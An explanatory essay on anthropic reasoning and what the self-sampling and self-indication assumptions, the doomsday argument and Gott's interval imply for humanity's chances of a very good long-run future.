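# Anthropic reasoning about the chances of a very good long-run future

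## The question, and the rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist, and that they exist where and when they do. Cosmologists use it when they ask why the physical constants of the universe permit life, and philosophers have devised many puzzles about it, often involving coin tosses that decide how many people come into being. It also bears on humanity's long-run future. If civilization lasts and spreads beyond Earth, the people born so far will be a tiny early fraction of everyone who ever lives. Such a future would require several further steps, each of which looks improbable. But life on Earth has already come through a series of steps that also look improbable, and people would not exist if it hadn't. Careful people disagree about what, if anything, can be inferred from this history about the steps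 that remain.

### The chain of steps

Call a future great if it is both very good and either very long or very populous. For a lifeless planet like the early Earth, the probability of a great future is a product:

P(great future) = P(life) × P(intelligence | life) × P(survival to the present | …) × P(surviving powerful technology | …) × P(spreading | …) × P(using the future well | …)

The vertical bar means "given", and the dots stand for all the earlier steps. The list is coarse. A biologist would split the first two factors into many more, and someone worried about engineered pathogens or uncontrolled AI would do the same to the fourth.

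The first three factors cover steps that have already happened. Life arose, it became intelligent, and humans have so far survived the nuclear age, though with some narrow escapes. *Observer selection effects*, a handout by Sandberg from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, lists several, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a training tape loaded by mistake into the US early-warning computer in 1979, and a false alarm in 1983 that might have escalated had the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov followed protocol. The first three factors therefore drop out of the calculation, and humanity's chance is the product of the last three. If each is 50%, the chance is 12.5%; if each is 90%, it is about 73%.

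Someone who knew those three numbers would not need anthropic reasoning, but nobody knows them. A person who is unsure how dangerous powerful technology is has several hypotheses to consider, and these may imply different numbers of observers, living at different times. If they do, the person's own existence and place in history may be evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones because the factors depend on one another. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives the example of a world that only just avoids extinction through somebody's deliberate effort. Such a world is more likely than average to be uncoordinated or badly directed, so we should expect its future to be worse than that of a world that was never in danger.

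### Survival and a great future

MacAskill reduces the part of the chain still ahead to two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a future made roughly worthless by extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve. His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. Their product is 8% of the best feasible value. Raising Surviving to 100% would add 2 percentage points to that, while raising Flourishing to 100% would add 72.

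*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends the low figure for Flourishing. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly-great future as one with at least half of that value. It uses gambles to set the scale, so a future has less than half the value of the best one if having it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best future and near-term extinction.

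A very good long-run future is a demanding standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time are happy and free, war has ended and Earth's environment has recovered. They doubt that even this future would qualify. Its people might own digital minds that deserve rights, or there might be far too few people, and they might never notice either problem because they would have what they wanted.

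Why should one flaw cost so much? Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may behave like a product of factors rather than a sum. In their toy model each factor is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With five factors the average factor is still 0.5, but the expected product is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th scores 0.48. Taking 0.48 as the best feasible score, a mostly-great future has to reach 0.24, and a product of five such numbers gets that high only about 1.5% of the time. The independence assumption does a good deal of the work in this result. A society wise enough to get one of these questions right is probably likelier to get the others right, and any such correlation would make mostly-great futures more common. (This product multiplies amounts of value, where the chain of steps multiplies probabilities.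 The two resemble each other in that one bad factor ruins the whole.)

Their other argument considers how a moral view might assign value to resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly-great future must put most of what humanity can reach, some 20 billion galaxies, to something very near its best use. Views that cap the value of the universe as a whole have much the same implication, because humanity adds only a tiny part of the total, and over so small a range value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the cap applies only to the difference humanity makes, and goods and bads count separately, a tiny proportion of bads across a vast civilization is enough to prevent a mostly-great future. The only view they find that is easier to satisfy subtracts bads from goods before applying a low cap, and on that view a slight shift in the balance can move a future from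 worthless to nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. It implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that would be wonderful in absolute terms. A reader who finds this incredible has some reason to doubt the premises.

Even if the target is that narrow, humanity may still be likely to hit it, because people can aim for it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay from Forethought, the research organisation that published the series, points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. The 1.5% estimate above describes futures drawn at random, so it does not account for people's efforts to bring about a good one.

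The essay is still cautious about how well people will aim at the good. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them alien and not be moved by them. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Trade offers more hope. For example, a majority content with a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, while a minority who want as much wellbeing as possible could have the other galaxies, and both would get nearly all they wanted. But one group might extort another by threatening to create what the other most abhors, which could undo those gains. And if nobody aims at the good, hitting a narrow target would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something else steered people there, as natural selection produced wings without anyone wanting them. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given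 survival, below 1% of what it might be. These arguments moved him to between 5% and 10%. That figure is an average over futures, not the probability that the future is mostly great.

Most anthropic arguments concern how many observers there will be and for how long, not how good the future will be, and a long, populous future may be mediocre. These arguments bear on the chance of a great future because length or numbers are part of what makes it great. An argument that humanity will probably end soon directly lowers that chance. An argument that humanity will probably last and spread removes one obstacle, but doesn't change how likely a long, populous future is to be great.

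### Evidence that needs someone to observe it

Suppose you pull a hundred fish out of a pond and every one is more than six inches long. If the net lets smaller fish through, the catch is no evidence about whether the pond holds any. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, begins with this example and credits it to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. An observation selection effect is a bias of the same kind in which the filter is the observer's own existence. Some situations contain no observers, so nobody gets evidence from them.

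The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily. Whether it arises on one Earth-like planet in ten or one in a trillion, everybody who considers the question comes from a planet where it did arise. Bostrom adds that polling every intelligent species in the cosmos would not help, because all of them would report that life had evolved on their planet too. But he notes that our existence does count against a hypothesis that makes intelligent life so rare that it would probably have arisen nowhere.

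Correcting for a filter is harder than noticing it, because it requires a rule for turning "I exist, and this is what I see" into probabilities. There are two main candidates.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

Bostrom starts from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. He illustrates it with a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, so a prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his own is blue. SSA does not assume that souls were literally assigned to bodies at random.

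Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. A wiki entry, *Self-Indication Assumption*, describes this as reasoning as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, each weighted by the probability that they exist. A hypothesis with many observers therefore gains only in proportion to how likely it was to begin with.

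Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, a doctoral thesis that defends SIA, sets the two rules side by side as ways of adjusting the same prior. Start with a probability P(w) for each way the world might be, w, based on ordinary evidence such as cosmology or the known risks of extinction. Let n(w) be the number of observers in that world whose evidence is exactly the same as yours, and R(w) the number in your reference class. Then each world receives a weight:

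SSA: P(w) × n(w) / R(w)

SIA: P(w) × n(w)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the final probabilities. SSA uses the share of the reference class that is in your position, and SIA uses the number of people in your position.

A simple example shows how much SSA and SIA can differ. A fair coin decides whether one person will ever exist (heads) or ten (tails). Each person wakes in an identical sealed room. You wake in such a room, knowing only the set-up. Under SSA, the share of the reference class in your position is 1/1 on heads and 10/10 on tails, so the weights are equal and the probability of tails is 1/2. Under SIA, the weights are 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 10, so the probability of tails is 10/11, or about 91%.

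A follower of SSA can argue that somebody was bound to wake up however the coin landed, so waking up is no evidence about the coin. A follower of SIA can imagine a thousand runs of the experiment. About 500 people would wake after heads and 5,000 after tails, so most people who wake in such a room do so after tails. If all those runs really took place in one universe, a follower of SSA would also give tails a probability of 10/11, since each person would count as a random pick from the 5,500. The two camps disagree about the single run, where the larger population may not exist at all, largely because they disagree about whether merely possible people should count.

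### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA requires a choice of reference class, which SIA does not. Carlsmith changes the coin case so that heads creates one human and nine chimpanzees, and tails creates ten humans. You wake as a human. If your reference class contains only humans, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2, as before. If it also includes chimpanzees, only a tenth of the class is in your position on heads, compared with all of it on tails, so the probability of heads drops to 1/11.

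Under SIA the answer is 1/11 on either definition. An introductory essay, *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, explains why with the example of Bob, whose definition of "observer" covers twice as many creatures in some world as yours does. SIA, applied on top of SSA, leads Bob to double that world's weight. SSA then leads him to halve it, because a random pick from the larger class is half as likely to be someone in his position, so his final probabilities match yours. The same essay says the biggest problem with SIA is the lack of a good reason to believe it, and Bostrom rejects the assumption outright.

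For some problems a whole observer is too large a unit, because what people know also changes over time. In a later chapter of his book, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom introduces the observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's existence. He also introduces the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), under which you treat your present observer-moment as a random pick from its reference class. If the only observer there will ever be is a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, he should at any point give probability 2/3 to being in the first room, since two thirds of his moments are there.

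Reasoning about observer-moments leaves even more freedom in choosing the reference class. In another of Bostrom's cases, a fair coin toss creates a black-bearded and a white-bearded observer on heads, and only a black-bearded one on tails. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light with a mirror, and each hour of each person's time counts as one observer-moment. One person has just seen that his beard is black. If all moments share one reference class, his current moment is one of two on tails and one of four on heads, so his probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the class includes only the moments of people who have seen a black beard, his probability stays at 1/2. Bostrom welcomes this freedom because it lets him keep self-sampling while rejecting some conclusions he finds hard to believe. Carlsmith objects that SSA's reference classes are unexplained and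 indeterminate.

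## The case that being early makes a long future unlikely

Suppose self-sampling is the right rule and humanity settles much of the galaxy. A random pick from all humans who ever live would then almost never be someone alive today. If humanity instead dies out within a few centuries, people alive today come somewhere in the middle, where a random pick could easily land. According to the doomsday argument, this contrast is evidence that the total number of humans will be small.

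The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to scientific writing on the far future, the philosopher John Leslie was the first to publish it, in 1989. The physicist Holger Nielsen published an early version the same year. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently developed a somewhat different version and published it in 1993.

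### From birth rank to a small total

Your birth rank is your place in the order of all human births. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research group, estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, and only about half a billion have been born since. The figure is rough because no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the human past, and almost half of the estimated births come before the year 1. PRB thinks its method may undercount, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls the figure far too small. But the calculation below gives the same answer for any rank under 200 billion.

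The example comes from Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. Suppose there are only two possibilities: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. You have thought about asteroids, nuclear war and the other known dangers, and you give the smaller total a probability of 5%. Now take your birth rank into account. If you are a random pick from all humans, the probability of having any particular rank is 1 divided by the total, so your rank is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total. Bayes's theorem then gives:

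P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) / (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) = 50 / (50 + 0.95) ≈ 98%

With 117 billion people already born, a total of 200 billion would leave 83 billion still to be born. PRB projects about 135 million births a year until 2035. At that rate, the last human would be born roughly 600 years from now.

The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two totals, so the argument counts most heavily against the largest futures. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, puts humanity's chance of colonizing the whole galaxy, and so multiplying its population by about a billion, at about one in a billion. Only extreme optimism beforehand can offset the shift. If the larger total is a thousand times the smaller, someone who initially gave the smaller total a probability of only 0.1% would end up giving it about 50%.

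A realistic calculation would need a prior probability for every possible total, N. Gott has proposed a prior proportional to 1/N, which expresses ignorance of even the rough size of the total. Multiplying it by the likelihood, also 1/N, gives a probability of 1/c that the total will be more than c times your own rank. If your rank is 117 billion, there is a 5% chance that more than about 2.3 trillion people will ever live. Bostrom points out that nobody has to accept this prior. Leslie, for example, expects that if humanity survives long enough to start colonizing space, it will probably last very long in very large numbers. His view puts most of the probability on quite small and very large totals, much as the two-way example does.

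The conclusion is about how many people there will be, not how long humanity will last. Carter (2004), in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, says that either a catastrophe will cut our numbers off fairly soon, or they will decline gradually, in which case the decline must start even sooner but could last a relatively long time. A small population could survive for millions of years without adding much to the total.

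### Gott's interval

Gott reasons about time instead of births. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He hadn't timed his visit to the wall's construction or fall, so he assumed it came at a random moment in the wall's existence. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the future is three times as long as the past, and at the end it is a third as long. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

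For a 95% prediction, the same reasoning assumes that the present falls in the middle 95% of the lifetime. If 1/40 of the lifetime has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if 39/40 has passed, the future is 1/39 as long. Gott (1993) applies this to our species in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. From a past of 200,000 years, he predicts a future of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. He calls the underlying idea, that your moment of observation is not special, the Copernican principle.

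In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Caves (2008) argues that Gott takes a statement that is true in one situation and applies it to another. Caves starts with w(T), the probability you would give to each total duration T before learning how old the thing is. If many walls were begun at random times, a wall that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be standing when you arrive, so the durations of standing walls are distributed in proportion to T × w(T). Given T, every age between zero and T is equally likely, which contributes a factor of 1/T. When you learn the wall's age, the two factors cancel, leaving w(T) with every duration shorter than the observed age ruled out. Learning that a wall is eight years old therefore tells you only that it lasts at least eight years, and you should otherwise rely on what you already believed about how long such walls last.

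Gott's formula does follow from this calculation if w(T) is proportional to 1/T², which is the prior of someone who can identify no time scale for the thing in question. An earlier derivation, which Gott endorsed, used 1/T instead, but Caves shows that it omits the factor for longer-lasting things being more likely to be found in progress. So using Gott's rule to predict from a known age amounts to adopting a very specific prior, even though the rule seems to need none.

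Caves illustrated the point in 1999 by collecting the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before then. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the list. Caves agrees that it does, because about half of any such group are in the first half of their lives. But this doesn't give a particular eleven-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 22. All six had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

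Gott's successes are less impressive given that he tested his predictions on groups of mixed ages, for which he and Caves expect the same result. He made predictions for 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows, and all 36 that had closed by 1997 fell within his limits. In *Space Longevity*, he later reported a success rate of 94.55% for 313 world leaders in power on a single day in 1993.

Gott would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Nor would he use it for a human lifespan, because statistics on other people give better predictions. He thinks it suits humanity because we know of only one human race and so have no such statistics. But people have some idea how often large asteroids strike, and some opinion about how likely a nuclear war is in a given century. Anyone with views like these has time scales in mind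 and so doesn't hold the 1/T² prior.

Still, Caves's criticism does not refute the Carter-Leslie argument, which adjusts whatever prior you start with. The cancelling factor in his calculation reflects the chance that a visitor to Berlin would find the wall standing. Unlike a tourist, who could have visited before the wall was built, nobody could have observed humanity before humans existed. In a comment on Caves in the Anthropic Preprint Archive's annotated bibliography, *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says that the interesting problems begin when the competing hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. Self-indication supplies a cancelling factor for that case, but it has to be defended separately.

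### Urns and amnesia

Leslie begins his defence of the doomsday argument with an urn example. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996) gives a version in which one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw a ball from the left-hand urn and it is number 7. If the odds were even before the draw, you should now be 99.999% sure that this urn holds ten balls. Leslie and Carter say that we should reason about our birth ranks in the same way.

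Drawing ball number 7 is evidence about which urn it came from because its probability differs between the two urns, and it would be evidence even if both probabilities were tiny. The same reasoning answers people who object that having a low rank proves nothing because every rank is improbable when there are many people.

A better objection is that you draw a ball without knowing its number, whereas you have always known roughly when you live. The amnesia chamber, a case Bostrom takes from Leslie, is meant to answer this. You are in an isolation chamber, have forgotten your birth rank, and think it equally likely that few people will ever live and that many will. If you learned that your rank was higher than the smaller total, you would be certain that there were many. So if you learn that your rank is low enough to fit either total, you must become more confident in the smaller one. Otherwise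 learning your rank could lower your confidence in the smaller total but never raise it, and somebody could exploit this incoherence by selling you a set of bets on which you were sure to lose. On the totals used earlier, everyone has a rank below 200 billion if there are few people, and one person in a thousand does if there are many, so the odds again shift toward the smaller total by a factor of a thousand.

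Bostrom argues that you should adjust your estimate of extinction risk for your birth rank even though you have always known the date. He says it matters only whether you have taken the evidence fully into account, not when you got it. Most people who estimate the risk of extinction from asteroids and wars have never asked how probable their birth rank would be under each hypothesis about how long humanity will last, so their estimates still need this adjustment.

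I find this convincing as an answer to the point about timing. But the chamber example doesn't show how confident you should be in the larger total before you learn your rank. The argument assumes that the amnesiac should start from the ordinary estimate of the risks, which a believer in self-indication denies.

Others reject the comparison with a random draw. The physicist Freeman Dyson objected strongly to the argument. Carter thinks Dyson was giving prior probability only to the position he actually occupied, which would mean that his date of birth was not evidence of anything. In Carter's view, this draws an artificial line between oneself and other people who are plainly comparable. *Against Self-Location* (2024) raises a different objection, that no physical process assigns you to one life or another. On this view, a person may set their credences as if they had been randomly placed,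 but they are not rationally required to. If that is right, the doomsday shift is optional.

Self-sampling does not assume such a process, and Bostrom defends the rule with an argument from science. If the universe is large enough, somebody somewhere makes every possible observation, including mistaken measurements of gravity. A theory that predicts the wrong strength of gravity would then be compatible with the fact that somebody has observed the strength we observe. To count our measurements against the theory, we need to say that it makes *our* observing that strength unlikely. Self-sampling lets us say this by setting the probability equal to the share of observers who observe that strength. This is a good reason to want some rule of this kind, but a weaker reason to want the version that treats all humans, past and future, as one pool.

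### Early humans, and Adam and Eve

A Stone Age philosopher who thought of the doomsday argument would have concluded that probably nowhere near 117 billion people would ever live. She would have been wrong, which looks like a reason to distrust the argument.

Bostrom answers that probabilistic reasoning always misleads people in unusual positions, and that the very first humans are in an unusual position. On the 1/N prior, for example, everybody is 95% confident that the total number of humans will be less than twenty times their own birth rank. Whatever the total turns out to be, the first 5% of humans are wrong and the rest are right. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) reply similarly in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about national populations could reasonably give a probability of 3/4 to Monaco having more people than the United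 States. Ordinary statistics also produces misleading samples now and then, and nobody concludes that the method is faulty. Conversely, they accept that the last human alive, if she somehow knew that she was the last, should regard that as some evidence that few people had lived before her. In practice she would know so much about the past that it would hardly affect her view.

This answers the objection as stated. But the 95% success rate applies to all the people in one history. It doesn't follow that 95% of the people with ranks like ours, across all possible histories, would be right.

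The hardest cases for self-sampling come from Bostrom himself. In one, Adam and Eve are the only two people, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent argues that they needn't worry about this. They were certain to be among the first two humans if they have no child, but the probability is only one in 2 billion if they have one and the total eventually reaches 4 billion. Starting from an even chance of pregnancy, Eve should therefore put the risk at about one in 2 billion, however much she knows about human reproduction.

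In a second case, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve now have a reliable way to produce a child, and they firmly resolve to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Ordinarily, the chance of that is one in ten thousand. But if the deer doesn't come, there will be billions of people, and Adam will have been one of the very first. On the same figures as before, the odds are about 200,000 to one that the deer will come. The same reasoning applies to past events. If Eve resolves to have a child unless the queen of spades is already on top of a deck that Adam shuffled that morning, she can be almost certain that it is.

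Bostrom argues that self-sampling doesn't give Adam magical powers. If there had really been an Adam who tried this, the deer would have been wherever they were going to be anyway, and almost certainly none would have come. We can say this because we know that billions of people came after him. Adam doesn't know that, so he would be reasonable to expect the deer, though mistaken. His resolution is a sign that the deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it doesn't cause them to come.

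That gets rid of the magic, but Adam is still supposed to be nearly certain that a deer is on its way. The same problem could arise long after the first two humans. Bostrom imagines an all-powerful world government in 2100 that faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each 90% likely. It resolves that if the bursts happen, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans enormously, and it can then be confident that they won't happen. Bostrom thinks we should doubt that such a government will ever exist, but he concedes that if we knew it would, and some other conditions held, self-sampling would imply that we should expect the bursts not to happen.

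Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, finds it simpler to conclude that the reasoning is wrong, and that the doomsday argument is therefore wrong too. He adds the case of a gambler who plans to spend her winnings on space colonies and who, by the same reasoning, should expect fair dice to fall against her. Bostrom himself calls the results of his cases deeply counterintuitive and suggests that a narrower reference class might avoid them. In the annotated bibliography, Bostrom also says that he does not think the doomsday argument is valid. I think the cases seriously weaken the argument, because Adam's calculation is the doomsday calculation with different numbers, and anyone who accepts one and rejects the other needs to identify a relevant difference between them.

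### Which humans count?

So far the reference class has been *Homo sapiens*. It might instead include every species of *Homo*, or only those people who know the doomsday argument. Leslie thinks much of this choice is harmless. If you want to know how many red balls are in an urn, you have to decide whether pink ones count, and a different decision just means you are asking a different question.

That can't be the whole answer, as Bostrom pointed out in 1996. If the class included oak trees as well as humans, your place in the order of all humans and oaks would be evidence about the future number of oaks, which is absurd, since you could not have been an oak. If the class included only people born no earlier than you, you would always be at the beginning of it and would have to expect the end at once. Leslie, following a suggestion of Carter's, accepts even this last class. He says that the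 human race was so unlikely to end in the week you were born that no absurd prediction follows. Bostrom replies that the ordinary evidence about extinction is the same whichever class you choose, while the size of the shift varies with the class, so a low prior could offset one of the shifts but not all of them.

The table shows how much the choice can matter. It uses the rule from the doomsday calculation, which weights each hypothesis by 1 divided by the total size of the class. It also uses two figures invented for illustration, 117 billion for the members of earlier species of *Homo* and ten million for the people who have come across the argument so far. The last row also assumes that everyone born from now on will come across it.

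| Reference class | Members so far | Probability that 200 billion humans ever live, not 200 trillion (5% beforehand) | Probability that humanity ends in ten years, not after 83 billion more births (1% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All *Homo* | 234 billion | 97% | 1.3% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 117 billion | 98% | 1.7% |
| People who know the argument | 10 million | 99% | 38% |

The three classes give nearly the same result for the comparison between 200 billion and 200 trillion. But using the narrowest class raises the risk that humanity will end within ten years from 1% to 38%, merely because people started discussing the argument recently.

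Brewer and colleagues defend the 1/N factor as part of a method they call full indexical conditioning. They think the reference class problem is only apparent. The fraction of all *Homo* that is you equals the fraction of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens* multiplied by the fraction of *Homo sapiens* that is you, so a doomsday argument about the genus will be consistent with one about the species. They add that the class must be at least as large as the group you are asking about. This excludes the last row of the table, because the question there is about all humans.

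It doesn't make the first two rows agree. Their calculation holds the fraction of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens* fixed while the total varies. But the earlier species are extinct, so every future birth raises that fraction. The discrepancy is small here, but becomes large if the class includes many more creatures that lived before us. If there had been 100 trillion of them, and only humans were added from now on, the 5% in the first comparison would rise to 14% instead of 98%. A believer in the doomsday argument therefore needs a reason to exclude those creatures.

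The same difficulty arises with whoever comes after us. Gott includes intelligent machines and genetically engineered successors in our reference class. He says that if some present discovery were going to produce vast numbers of them, you should ask why you are not one of them already. Bostrom allows that our descendants may become, or build themselves into, beings outside our reference class. Our low birth rank would then be no evidence about how many of them there will be, and the argument would be compatible with a great future populated mainly by such beings.

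## The case that existing at all cancels the doomsday argument

Leslie thinks that an amnesiac who has forgotten when she was born should start from the ordinary estimate of the risks and become gloomier on learning that she was born early. Followers of SIA think she should start out much more hopeful, because she exists and a larger total population would have given her more chances to exist. When she learns that she was born early, she loses exactly this extra confidence and returns to the ordinary estimate.

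### The calculation

Olum derives this in two steps. Because you exist, multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by N, the number of people who will ever live if it is true. Then multiply by 1/N, the probability of having your particular birth rank among N people:

P(hypothesis | you exist and have your rank) ∝ P(hypothesis) × N × 1/N = P(hypothesis)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The two factors cancel for any total at least as large as your own rank. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which the probability, based on the known dangers, is 5% for a total of 200 billion people and 95% for 200 trillion. Only the ratio between the totals matters, so the table counts the smaller as 1 and the larger as 1,000.

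| What you take into account | Weight of 200 billion | Weight of 200 trillion | Probability of 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known dangers only | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| The dangers and your rank (SSA alone) | 0.05 | 0.00095 | 98% |
| The dangers and your existence, rank unknown (SIA) | 0.05 | 950 | 0.005% |
| The dangers, your existence and your rank (SIA) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |

In their 2003 reply to Olum, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković credit the idea to Dennis Dieks, who put it forward in 1992, though not very clearly. Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have discovered this independently and published it in 1999.

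Carlsmith gets the same answer without the intermediate figure of 0.005%, because his formula for SIA counts only the people whose evidence matches yours exactly. However long humanity lasts, only one human has your birth rank, so the 5% stays the same. He prefers this presentation because it makes SIA look less like one extreme shift that happens to offset another.

If you thought humanity had a 60% chance of dying out early before considering these arguments, you should still think so. The optimistic third row of the table applies only to someone who doesn't know when she lives. SIA therefore removes one reason to expect a short future but gives no reason to expect a long one. It also has a pessimistic implication when hypotheses disagree about how many planets reach our stage. Olum ends his paper by warning that the dangers are serious even if they are no larger than they first appeared.

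### Why existing might be evidence

In Olum's version of the coin toss, God creates ten people in numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Seeing your number raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 99% under SSA, and from 1% to 1/2 under SIA. If God had created both groups, everyone would agree that you were probably in the larger one before you saw your number, and equally likely to be in either one afterwards. Olum thinks you should reason the same way about a group that only might have existed.

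To show where the two sides disagree, Olum replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. In one version, she draws ten of them at random on heads or a thousand on tails. You are a hundred times likelier to be drawn on tails, and this offsets the evidence of a low room number. In another version, she has promised you a place however the coin lands. Your presence is then no evidence about the coin, and a low number does make heads 99% likely. Olum argues that believers in the doomsday argument treat their own existence as if someone had promised it to them. At most ten people could hold such a promise, since heads leaves room for only ten, but everybody in God's rooms can reason this way. A follower of SSA will answer that she assumes only that somebody would exist, but she still needs to explain why she may treat that somebody as herself.

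Olum also points out a strange jump in SSA. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates a smaller number that you know. If that number is zero, your existence rules out heads. As the number falls toward zero, the probability of heads under SIA falls smoothly toward zero too. Under SSA, it stays at 1/2 as long as heads creates at least one person, then drops to zero when heads creates no one.

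*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a defence of SIA in the journal *Synthese*, makes the rule seem natural with an analogy. There are a gigantic number of eggs, each of which would become a particular person, and either they all hatch or only a few million do. If you hatched, that is strong evidence that they all did, because your egg would otherwise probably have stayed shut. The paper adds that this inference would be undeniable if each possible person had spent a few seconds in the egg thinking about the odds, and that those few seconds can't be what justifies it.

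The weak point of the egg analogy is that an egg is a real object with a real chance of hatching, while critics of SIA deny that possible people are waiting anywhere. Carlsmith favours SIA, but he is also uneasy about such pictures. He tells a similar story in which God pulls people out of a hat, and he admits that it relies on suspicious metaphysical assumptions and becomes obscure if the hat holds infinitely many people.

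### The price of rejecting it

The stronger case for SIA is that using SSA without it leads to implausible conclusions. Adam should be confident that a deer will limp past his cave, and the gambler should be confident that fair dice will fall against her. Under SIA, both should expect the usual odds.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* extends the charge to every rival of SIA. Consider an Adam who doesn't know that he is the first human. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human has enough to bring the total to ten billion. If the total is ten billion, he is probably not the first. He then learns that he is. By ordinary probability, he must now be almost certain that he will have no descendants. Suppose God then tells him that he will have the billions of descendants unless twenty coins all land heads, which normally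 has about a one-in-a-million chance. Adam should now be confident, at odds of roughly 9,500 to one, that all twenty will land heads.

Some philosophers have proposed an incoherent response, in which Adam's confidence in a large population stays the same when the voice tells him he is first. Had he learned that he was not first, he would have become certain that there were many people. If learning that he is first left his confidence unchanged, he could foresee that learning his rank would on average raise it, so he should have raised it already. The only other way to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion is to favour the larger population from the start, in proportion to its size.

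In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, a 2001 critique of SIA, Ćirković defends such results much as Bostrom defends Adam's. He says that people who find them absurd are confusing objective chances with degrees of belief. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that you can have reason to believe in an improbable past event because it explains something you now observe, but twenty coins that nobody has tossed explain nothing about Adam's present situation.

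Olum also objects that, under SSA, humanity's prospects depend on whether there are civilizations so remote that they could never affect us. If the universe holds many civilizations, some brief and some lasting, then most observers live in the lasting ones. That gives even a follower of SSA a reason to think she lives in a lasting one, which offsets the doomsday shift, but she has no such reason if humanity is alone.

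These arguments give good reason to favour hypotheses with larger populations when estimating how long one's own species will last. They do not settle whether to do the same when comparing rival theories of physics, and the best-known objection to SIA concerns this second use.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom sets his story in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2, and theoretical considerations favour neither. Both theories describe a finite universe, but T1 implies a trillion trillion observers and T2 a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother. She argues that because she exists and T2 implies a trillion times as many observers, T2 is about a trillion times more likely to be true.

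Under SIA she is right. Her case matches the third row of the table because nobody in the story knows their rank among all the observers in the cosmos, so nothing returns the probability to its starting value. Even if earlier experiments had favoured T1 by a thousand to one, she would still favour T2 by a billion to one. Bostrom and Ćirković consider this close to a refutation of SIA.

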